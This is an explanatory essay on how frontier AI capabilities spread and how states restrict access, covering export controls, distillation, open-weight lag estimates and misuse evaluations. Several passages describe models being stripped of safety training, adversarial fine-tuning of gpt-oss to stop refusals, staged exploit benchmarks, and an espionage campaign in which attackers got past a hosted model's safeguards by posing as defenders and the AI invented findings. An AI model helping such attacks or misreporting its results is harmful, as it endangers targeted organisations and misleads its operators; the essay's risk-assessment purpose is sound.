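# The spread of frontier AI capabilities and why states open or restrict access to them

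## What does it mean for AI capabilities to proliferate?

AI proliferation is the spread of an AI capability to more actors, by any route. It concerns governments because very few companies can build the most capable models. Those companies are in the United States and China, the two producer states. Each government has some power over who else may use or copy its companies' models.

Suppose a domestic company has trained a model that finds software flaws better than most experts do. Defenders can use it to find and repair flaws, but attackers can use it to find the same flaws and break in. The government can let anyone in the world download the model, require the company to keep it on its own servers and give only vetted customers online access, or bar anyone abroad from using it.

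In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company gave the model to eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but warned that such capabilities would soon spread anyway.

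In June the company released two successors on similar foundations. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Fable 5 went to the public with extra restrictions and Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Export controls require government permission before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign recipients, and Chow describes the order as the first such control to target specific AI models.

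The Chinese developer Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 openly, but in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI opened wider access through its own service, and finally it published the model for download. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI co-wrote.

### From hosted access to a public download

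A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Some definitions are narrower, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) counts only models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Defining the frontier by capability alone leaves open whether a given model is dangerous.

Developers control access to a model mainly by releasing or withholding its weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without paying to train it again. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most of these releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can use and modify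 the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Under hosted access, the developer keeps the weights and users send requests to its service, which lets the developer monitor, limit or end their use.

A developer can keep a model for its own staff, sell hosted access to everyone or only to approved customers, let approved researchers download the weights under conditions, or let anyone download them freely. Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered security professionals three tiers of hosted access with safety filters that block less than the ordinary ones. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) acknowledges that tighter control keeps out misusers but may also slow beneficial adoption.

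Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, identifies the public release of the weights as the most important step along this range. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer update a filter, close an account or shut the whole system down.

### How capabilities spread, and what a state can control

Other developers can build an equivalent model themselves if they have chips, skilled people and some knowledge of what works. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that others commonly matched or beat newly announced results within one to two years, since many of the best models relied on simple techniques and freely available data. The gap has changed since then. A state can restrict exports of chips, make it harder for experts to work for a rival, or discourage publication of methods. Chips are the easiest of these to hold back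 because they have properties that a researcher's ideas lack. Kembery (2024), citing earlier work in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, lists them: computing hardware can be detected and quantified, suppliers can exclude buyers from it, and its supply chain is very concentrated.

Open release is the most direct way for AI capabilities to spread, and a state has almost no control over it after publication. The licence may forbid certain uses but is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese users put Meta's open-weight models to military use although the licence prohibited it.

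Theft and leaks can produce the same result against the developer's wishes. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the files on several websites. Weights can also be stolen before any release, so withholding a model does not prevent theft and, if anything, makes the stolen file more valuable. States can set security standards for the places that store weights and the people who have access to them. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3* proposes that such standards be audited and ideally international, because a file stolen in one country may spread everywhere.

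Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities, which doesn't require a copy of the other model's weights. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

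Those are a company's claims about its competitors, and the company also argues for export controls on chips. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much capability was transferred, and an early case suggests some caution about assuming it was a lot. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA with the outputs of an OpenAI model in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT, but Anderljung and colleagues note that later research found the method fell short of the larger model's capabilities. States can act against distillation at the account level by requiring identity checks or helping companies share the signs of a distillation campaign.

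Resold access also depends on accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says that the three developers reached the model through proxy services, and that one service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

A firm that cannot import advanced chips may still rent them in a data centre in a third country and use them to train or run its own model. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that US officials had earlier treated such services as outside the export rules because the provider shipped nothing to the user. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close that gap. Suppliers now need a licence if they know, or are aware of a high probability, that their hardware will give firms from China or certain other countries remote access to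 computing power above a set threshold, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

Cheaper training is the hardest route to proliferation to block, because it doesn't depend on anyone else's model. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less computation, so more and more actors can afford to reproduce what only the leader once could. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call this the access effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. If the cost of reaching some capability halved every year, a $100 million training run would cost about $3 million five years later. The leader can spend the same savings on a better model, so its lead need not shrink even as existing capabilities become cheaper to reproduce.

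Limits on chips become less effective as fewer chips are needed to reach a given capability. Kembery adds that rules which apply only above a certain amount of training computation would miss small but dangerous models. A state could try to slow the publication of efficient methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest instead that governments might require frontier developers to share information about their advanced models, so that others can prepare before the capability becomes cheap.

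### Who gains

A rival state has money, staff and time, and may well build its own equivalent regardless of what others decide. Organised groups with resources, such as criminal syndicates, are less capable than states but can retrain a model and pay for the hardware to run it. Opportunistic users mostly rely on what is readily available, such as a downloaded model or a published trick for getting round a model's refusals. Zhang reports a scale from the research organisation RAND that ranks the attackers who might try to steal model weights. Its second-lowest level is one competent person with a few weeks and up to $10,000, and its highest is a priority operation by the world's most capable cyber institutions.

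Once weights are public, these groups help one another, even unintentionally. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team strips out the safeguards and publishes the altered version, which ordinary users who could not have done that work then download and run. So it would be a mistake to judge an open release only by what its least skilled users could do alone.

Developers' safety policies are often vague about who might misuse their models. In the twelve policies Zhang compared, Magic, a start-up, specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others used only terms like "well-resourced" or "low-skilled", and some gave no description. DeepSeek and MiniMax, whose model weights anyone can download, have largely published no such descriptions.

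Most people who gain access mean no harm, and some of them repair the damage that others cause. Anthropic reports in its initial update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that, by its own count, the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws with Mythos Preview by 22 May 2026. It says that checking and patching the flaws has become the bottleneck. Defenders outside such a programme can do something similar with an open-weight model on their own machines, without a foreign company's approval. Open weights also let ordinary firms keep sensitive data on their premises or adapt a model to a language that its developer neglected. Some safety research requires the weights because hosted access does not let researchers look inside the model.

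### Three worries under one word

People who warn of proliferation may be worried about different things. One worry is misuse, where criminals, terrorists or other non-state actors gain the means to do serious harm. The Centre for Future Generations includes misuse in its definition of proliferation. Another worry is losing a lead over a rival. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) mentions growing American concern about Chinese firms improperly gaining an edge. A third is that nobody can recall released weights, so a mistaken decision to publish them is permanent.

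Proliferation can erode a country's lead, enable misuse, or put a model beyond its developer's control, and these effects do not always occur together. If China's government trained a model equal to America's best and guarded the weights well, the United States would lose its lead, but criminals would gain nothing. If an American company published a model that Chinese developers had already surpassed, the lead would hardly change, but a gang might gain a useful tool and the company could never take it back. Giving a foreign hospital monitored access to a model raises little concern on any of the three counts. Misuse depends on the absolute level of capability an actor reaches, while a lead depends on the gap between two developers, so cheaper training can put more tools in criminals' hands without narrowing the leader's advantage.

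Irreversibility is a little different from the other two because it does no harm by itself but removes the chance to correct an error. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 in the afternoon and announced the same day that it was shutting down both models for everyone. If the weights had been open, it could not have shut down the copies other people held. Even a repair may not reach such copies, because it works only where people choose to install it. Safeguards inside the model are weak protection in the meantime, as Tse and colleagues explain, since a small number of harmful training examples can undo them. Hosted access is also only partly reversible, because a developer can close a distiller's account but can't take back the answers already collected.

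Treaties that rely on tracking nuclear material are an awkward model for AI, partly because AI model weights can be copied. A state that hands over a kilogram of enriched uranium has a kilogram less, and the recipient needs an industrial plant to make more. When someone copies a model's weights, the owner keeps the original, the copy works just as well, and the copying costs almost nothing.

Running a copied model takes much more hardware than storing it. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running it at a useful speed requires spreading those weights over the fast memory of many specialised chips. For this reason, Tse and colleagues think the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. But people can rent chips, and distillation can transfer some of a large model's abilities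 to a small one. The hardware needed also depends on the scale of use. A rival state that wants to use a model across its army and economy needs an enormous amount, while a gang planning one break-in may need only a few rented servers for a month.

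## How quickly do other actors catch up with the frontier?

Researchers usually measure how fast AI capabilities spread by comparing open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. They run both on the same benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. The lag is how long it takes an open-weight model to match a given score after a closed model first reaches it. In 2026 most estimates fell between three and eight months, depending on the tasks and on what counted as a match.

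yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied the method in its simplest form. In June 2026 Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a single score built from several hard benchmarks. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. By June, though, the closed leader was Fable 5, with a score of 60. The 3.4 months are GLM-5.2's distance from GPT-5.4, and they leave out the nine points by which Fable 5 was ahead of both.

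### Estimates of the lag

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. It compared models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better. It then averaged the gaps between each day and the matching earlier date. The lag therefore grows by a day for every day without a better open release, whereas yaroslavvb counted only from release dates.

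Epoch's estimate of the average lag depends heavily on the words "not significantly better". Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times using random resamples of the benchmark results. It treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. If Epoch had required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag would have been six months.

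Epoch AI found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. The gap in index points was also slightly smaller then, at about seven points compared with eight in 2026. Eight points is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A stricter definition of a match adds two months to the lag, so a one-month increase is weak evidence that other actors are falling further behind.

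Epoch thinks its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed developers also leave some of their best models unreleased, and Epoch can only score models with enough public results.

A model's apparent lag behind the frontier can depend heavily on which tests are used. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) used a set of tests that it had committed to in advance, some of them not public, and placed the model level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro and the new GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition,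 but on an unpublished test of rewriting software tools in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

CAISI combined the results with a method that exam designers use, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are about 14 times as high. Under these assumptions, the eight-month lag is a large gap in performance. If V4 Pro solves a task one time in five, GPT-5.5 solves it nearly four times in five.

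Researchers have estimated the lag on hacking tasks separately because these tasks are central to the debate about misuse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public analysis of this lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It found that the leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's internal tests through most of 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

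The length of the lag depended on the kind of test. AISI set 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws in software and breaking codes. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at every difficulty level from novice to expert. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks, which required planning and carrying out a long chain of steps. On these tests, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the main network test it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had never been at the frontier for hacking.

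AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. Its figures may slightly understate what the open-weight models can do, since it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. Still, CAISI (2026) similarly found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on hacking. On CAISI's wider set of tests, GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

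Some later estimates of the lag are a little longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier's score from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that in September 2026 open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

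On 3 December, however, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, only 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, another open-weight model, 177 days behind. The same Kimi model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index when Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its scoring by then, so this 18-point gap and June's nine-point gap are not comparable. The gap still shows, again, that a model can be three months behind by one measure and far behind the leader by another.

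Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag for Chinese models could grow to nine months as the United States closes loopholes in chip rental and American developers defend against distillation. This forecast rests partly on a Reuters report that Z.AI had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

All these lags describe the past, because researchers can only date a match after it happens. If the leader makes a sudden jump, the measured lag grows only as months pass without anyone matching the new level. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking benchmarks when it appeared. AISI therefore warns that its estimate of four to seven months cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

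### What Kimi K3 could do

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, in July 2026. Their results show how much we can miss by measuring a model's lag behind the frontier in months. Moonshot had announced the model on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. It has 2.8 trillion weights (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment of its hacking ability on 23 July and updated it in August (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

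One test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model is given each flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. It first has to reach the faulty code and make the program crash. In later stages it has to read and change the program's memory, then take control of what the program does next. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target.

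Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month before, at 24%. But models earn credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20. The open-weight lag in complete browser attacks could not be measured in months at that point, because no tested open-weight model had achieved one. The Decoder notes that GLM-5.2 had not managed a full exploit either, and suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness, though the assessment itself gives no cause.

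The evaluators also tested the models on The Last Ones, the main network from AISI's earlier tests. It has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. As TechInformed points out, the steps don't all take the same amount of work, so reaching step 17 doesn't mean that Kimi K3 had done half the job.

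Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven of ten. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate can be enough for an attacker who is free to try again. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten of them would produce at least one success about 65% of the time.

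Those repeated attempts would be riskier on a real network. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a path for the attacker to find. The evaluators also gave the model its initial access. They conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone gives it access and directs it to attack.

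The comparison with closed models also calls for caution. The evaluators switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores don't show what an ordinary customer would get from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For users without special access, the gap in practical help with hacking may therefore be smaller than the scores suggest. Kimi K3's place on the evaluators' general hacking scale is also uncertain because it rests only on ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks all concern a single piece of software.

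### Cheaper training

An open release gives a capability to people who could never have trained the model themselves. Cheaper training lets more people train such a model, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same improvements raise the performance that every actor can get from a given budget, so the actors with the largest budgets tend to reach new levels of performance first.

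Under the access effect, a capability that costs C today will cost C/gᵗ after t years if training becomes g times more efficient each year. The cost of a $100 million capability would fall to about $11 million after two years if efficiency triples every year, or to about $2.8 million if it rises sixfold every year. An actor with $1 million, the budget of the student attacker in Magic's safety policy, would have to wait a little over four years to afford the capability in the slower case and about two and a half in the faster one.

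Suppose the leader still has $100 million after those two years of tripling efficiency. It can train a model that would have cost $900 million at the start, while an actor with $11 million can just afford a model at the old frontier. Efficiency has increased what both can afford ninefold, so the ratio between them depends only on their budgets.

Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on earlier research into training costs, write that the cost of staying at the frontier multiplies by between two and 3.5 each year. At that pace, the leader's $100 million budget would grow to between $400 million and $1.2 billion in two years. An actor whose budget stays flat would fall further behind the leader, even while gaining abilities that only the leader used to have.

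The calculation assumes that followers also learn the better methods. A leader that keeps its discoveries secret benefits immediately, while others have to wait until someone publishes, leaks or rediscovers them.

It is hard to establish how fast efficiency improves. Epoch's table of models allows a rough check because it lists the estimated training computation for some of them in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, got a higher index score with about 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as much. This implies that efficiency improved a little less than threefold per year, which is probably an underestimate because DeepSeek-V3 was also the better model. The estimate excludes any fall in the price of each operation.

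Other pairs of models in the table imply very different rates. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly above xAI's Grok 4, released less than seven months earlier, while using about one eighty-sixth of the computation. That pace would mean a more than thousandfold improvement in a year, which is not believable as a general rate. Epoch labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have used far more computation than the score required. Distillation can also distort such comparisons, because the student model's total excludes the computation used for the teacher model. On this evidence, tripling each year is a fair working assumption. A sixfold rise is possible, but two or three pairs of models can't confirm it.

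Capable models can also become cheaper to use. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The saving was smaller for GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6. These are advertised prices, which may not reflect what it costs to run the models.

Open weights also don't explain the whole saving. Much of the apparent saving comes from comparing a new model with an older, more expensive one. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

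### After the download

Someone who downloads a model still has to get it working, which can take time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes this delay in a mathematical model of release decisions. After an open release, each actor gains the capability when it gets the downloaded model working or when it obtains an adequate substitute another way, whichever comes first. Getting the model working can take almost no time for a company that already rents a data centre, but very long for a volunteer who maintains software in the evenings.

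Hardware accounts for much of that difference. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a specialised AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of fast memory, so just holding the weights would take about 20 of them. Compressing each weight to half a byte would cut that to ten, which is still far more memory than a home computer has. The analyst firm RedMonk considers running Kimi K3 locally unrealistic, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

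Ordinary computers can eventually run smaller models with abilities similar to the frontier's. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. There are therefore at least two lags, a shorter one for people who can rent a rack of specialised chips and a longer one for people using their own computers. Epoch AI's estimate of the longer lag predates the largest models of 2026 and may be out of date.

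Computing power also affects how much an actor can get out of a model once it is running. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, measured the hacking tasks that models could handle by how long they would take a human expert. GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of about 3.1 hours with two million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and 10.5 hours with ten million. It is a closed model, but the same should hold for a downloaded one. Two groups with identical copies of a model may therefore have quite different capabilities if one has the computing power to use five times as many tokens.

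Skilled staff matter for similar reasons. Someone has to connect the model to tools, divide a large job into parts and notice when the results are wrong. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign in which the attackers had an AI system do most of the tactical work but had to build the software that organised it. The model also invented some of its findings, so people had to check them. None of these benchmarks measures how long such work delays a typical group, since the evaluators supply the expertise themselves.

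For a whole country, the largest obstacle to catching up is the concentration of computing power. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. A government elsewhere can download Kimi K3 as soon as anyone else can, and rent a few servers so its experts can study the model or use it to check critical software. Offering the model to every hospital and ministry would take far more chips, and training a successor would take even more, at a cost that rises each year.

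## How much harm does wider access add?

The marginal risk of releasing an open-weight model is the harm the release adds beyond what people could already do with web searches, free hacking tools and other companies' AI services. A model that explains how a pathogen spreads adds little risk if an encyclopaedia explains it just as well, even if the model's answer looks alarming.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a six-step test based on how security specialists analyse threats to computer systems. The US government used the same idea later that year, and OpenAI used a version of it before releasing open weights in 2025.

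### The test applied to software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to the automated search for software flaws. The first step is to identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and with what resources. Here the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states, using the model to find flaws that let them break into systems.

The second step is to assess the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had programs that search for flaws automatically and free toolkits for testing whether a system can be broken into. They need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them. The third step is to list the existing defences. Defenders can run the same search programs on their own software, companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and a well-designed system has several layers of protection so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.

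The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make things worse. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had successfully used an open model to automate the search for flaws. They also doubted that hosted access would be much safer, because an attacker's request to find flaws can look just like a defender's.

The fifth step is to judge how easily people could defend against any new risk. Researchers had already used language models to improve a popular program for finding software flaws, and defenders have better access to their own systems than intruders do. The final step is to state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

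On that basis they judged the marginal risk to be low. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Users could tune open image models to depict a particular person, many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, and people had already suffered documented harm.

Some of the entries for software flaws are out of date, and an analyst who reran the test today could easily get a different answer. Mythos Preview finds flaws faster than people can patch them, so finding a flaw first no longer guarantees fixing it in time. Whether defenders have the better tools now depends partly on which defenders a developer admits to its restricted programmes.

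Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They argued that those six did not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk to society, though they did not call the studies wrong.

### The US government's review

In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to review models with widely available weights. In July 2024 NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict the models then available.

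NTIA's *Background* chapter sets three conditions for calling a risk marginal. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, or from smaller AI models. And it must come from future releases, beyond the risk from weights that are already public. NTIA added that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

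According to NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter, no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than people could get from the internet. NTIA thought the added risk from hacking was unclear and probably varied with the attacker's existing skill. It expected the largest near-term effect to be on phishing and other ways of deceiving people into giving up access.

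NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting model weights or to rule out restrictions later. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds fixed in advance for each risk, and act when a threshold is crossed and the added risks substantially outweigh the benefits. It also wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model first showing a capability and an open model matching it. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks.

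President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025. The time open models take to catch up with closed ones has also shortened. The Center for AI Policy estimated it at about a year and a half in a comment cited in NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, while AISI's 2026 estimate for hacking was four to seven months. CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models now supply some of the evidence that NTIA wanted. But when the government restricted specific models in June 2026, it chose two hosted models whose weights Anthropic had never released.

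### A laboratory trial with novices

Some people fear that a model could guide an untrained person through biology work that normally takes years to learn. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the web and to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the web.

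Participants worked without human guidance over 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that researchers use to carry genes. The organisers stated the goals but gave no instructions for reaching them. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who used the web without AI (6.6%). The trial found no benefit from AI, but it could easily have missed one. Its designers had expected 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the web group to finish. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

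The AI group had somewhat better intermediate results. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the web group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining the data after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI probably helped a little, may not have helped at all, and is unlikely to have tripled a novice's chances on a typical task.

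The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not notice these errors. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

These findings apply to novices with a few hours of training in using AI. Someone with a biology degree might get much more from the same models, because they could spot bad answers and ask better questions. But the organisers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

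The trial compared AI with the web, not open models with hosted ones. It still bears on open release because the developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. The AI group had roughly the help novices would get from an open-weight model of the same ability with its safeguards removed. A hosted model would have given them some of that help anyway, so opening the weights should give people like these no more additional help than the trial measured.

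### An espionage campaign and simulated attacks

At least one large case of hacking with AI has been documented. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI system did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The system also invented findings, which the operators had to check.

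Nobody knows how many of the thirty organisations the group could have broken into without AI, so the harm AI added is hard to estimate. A state-sponsored group can hire skilled hackers, and this one relied largely on simple, freely available tools. Independent analysts thought the new elements were the number of operations the group could run and how it organised them.

The campaign is also not evidence against open weights in particular, because the attackers used a hosted model. They got round its safeguards by telling it that they were testing defences. But hosting did let Anthropic detect the campaign. Similarly, OpenAI told the US government that it could not have disrupted state-affiliated hackers who were using ChatGPT if the weights had been public. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* chapter also concludes from that case that adversaries may choose closed models even when open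 ones are available.

Official tests since then show the underlying ability improving quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on a simulated attack against a company network. Over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 per full attempt. No public model had finished it. By July, the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed a simulated attack of this kind once in ten attempts.

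At £65 an attempt, an attack that succeeds one time in ten costs only about £650 per success. But the NCSC found that attacks by current models are noisy and fairly easy to detect, so defenders who monitor their network might stop an attacker after the first failed attempt. The added risk is probably greatest for organisations whose networks nobody monitors. The known campaigns have mostly exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

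### Estimating the worst case before release

A developer that wants to publish weights has to consider how others could change the model. A model refuses dangerous requests because training adjusted its weights to make refusal likely, and anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to comply. NTIA cites researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its performance. A hosted service can add filters outside the model, but a person running a downloaded copy can leave them out. Özcan and colleagues note that users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it.

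Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, but others can add it later by training the model further. NTIA quotes an example from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security about Evo, an open model for designing biological molecules. Within a month of its release, others had trained it further with data on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans.

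OpenAI tried to anticipate such changes before it released its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing, enough to retrain gpt-oss extensively but not to build an equal model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

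They then trained it to be as capable as possible in each of two dangerous fields. For biology, they gave it a web browser and expert material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For hacking, they had it practise on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

OpenAI wanted to know whether the altered model would reach the High level in its safety policy, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. It also wanted to know whether gpt-oss would go well beyond existing open models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal safety advisers concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss.

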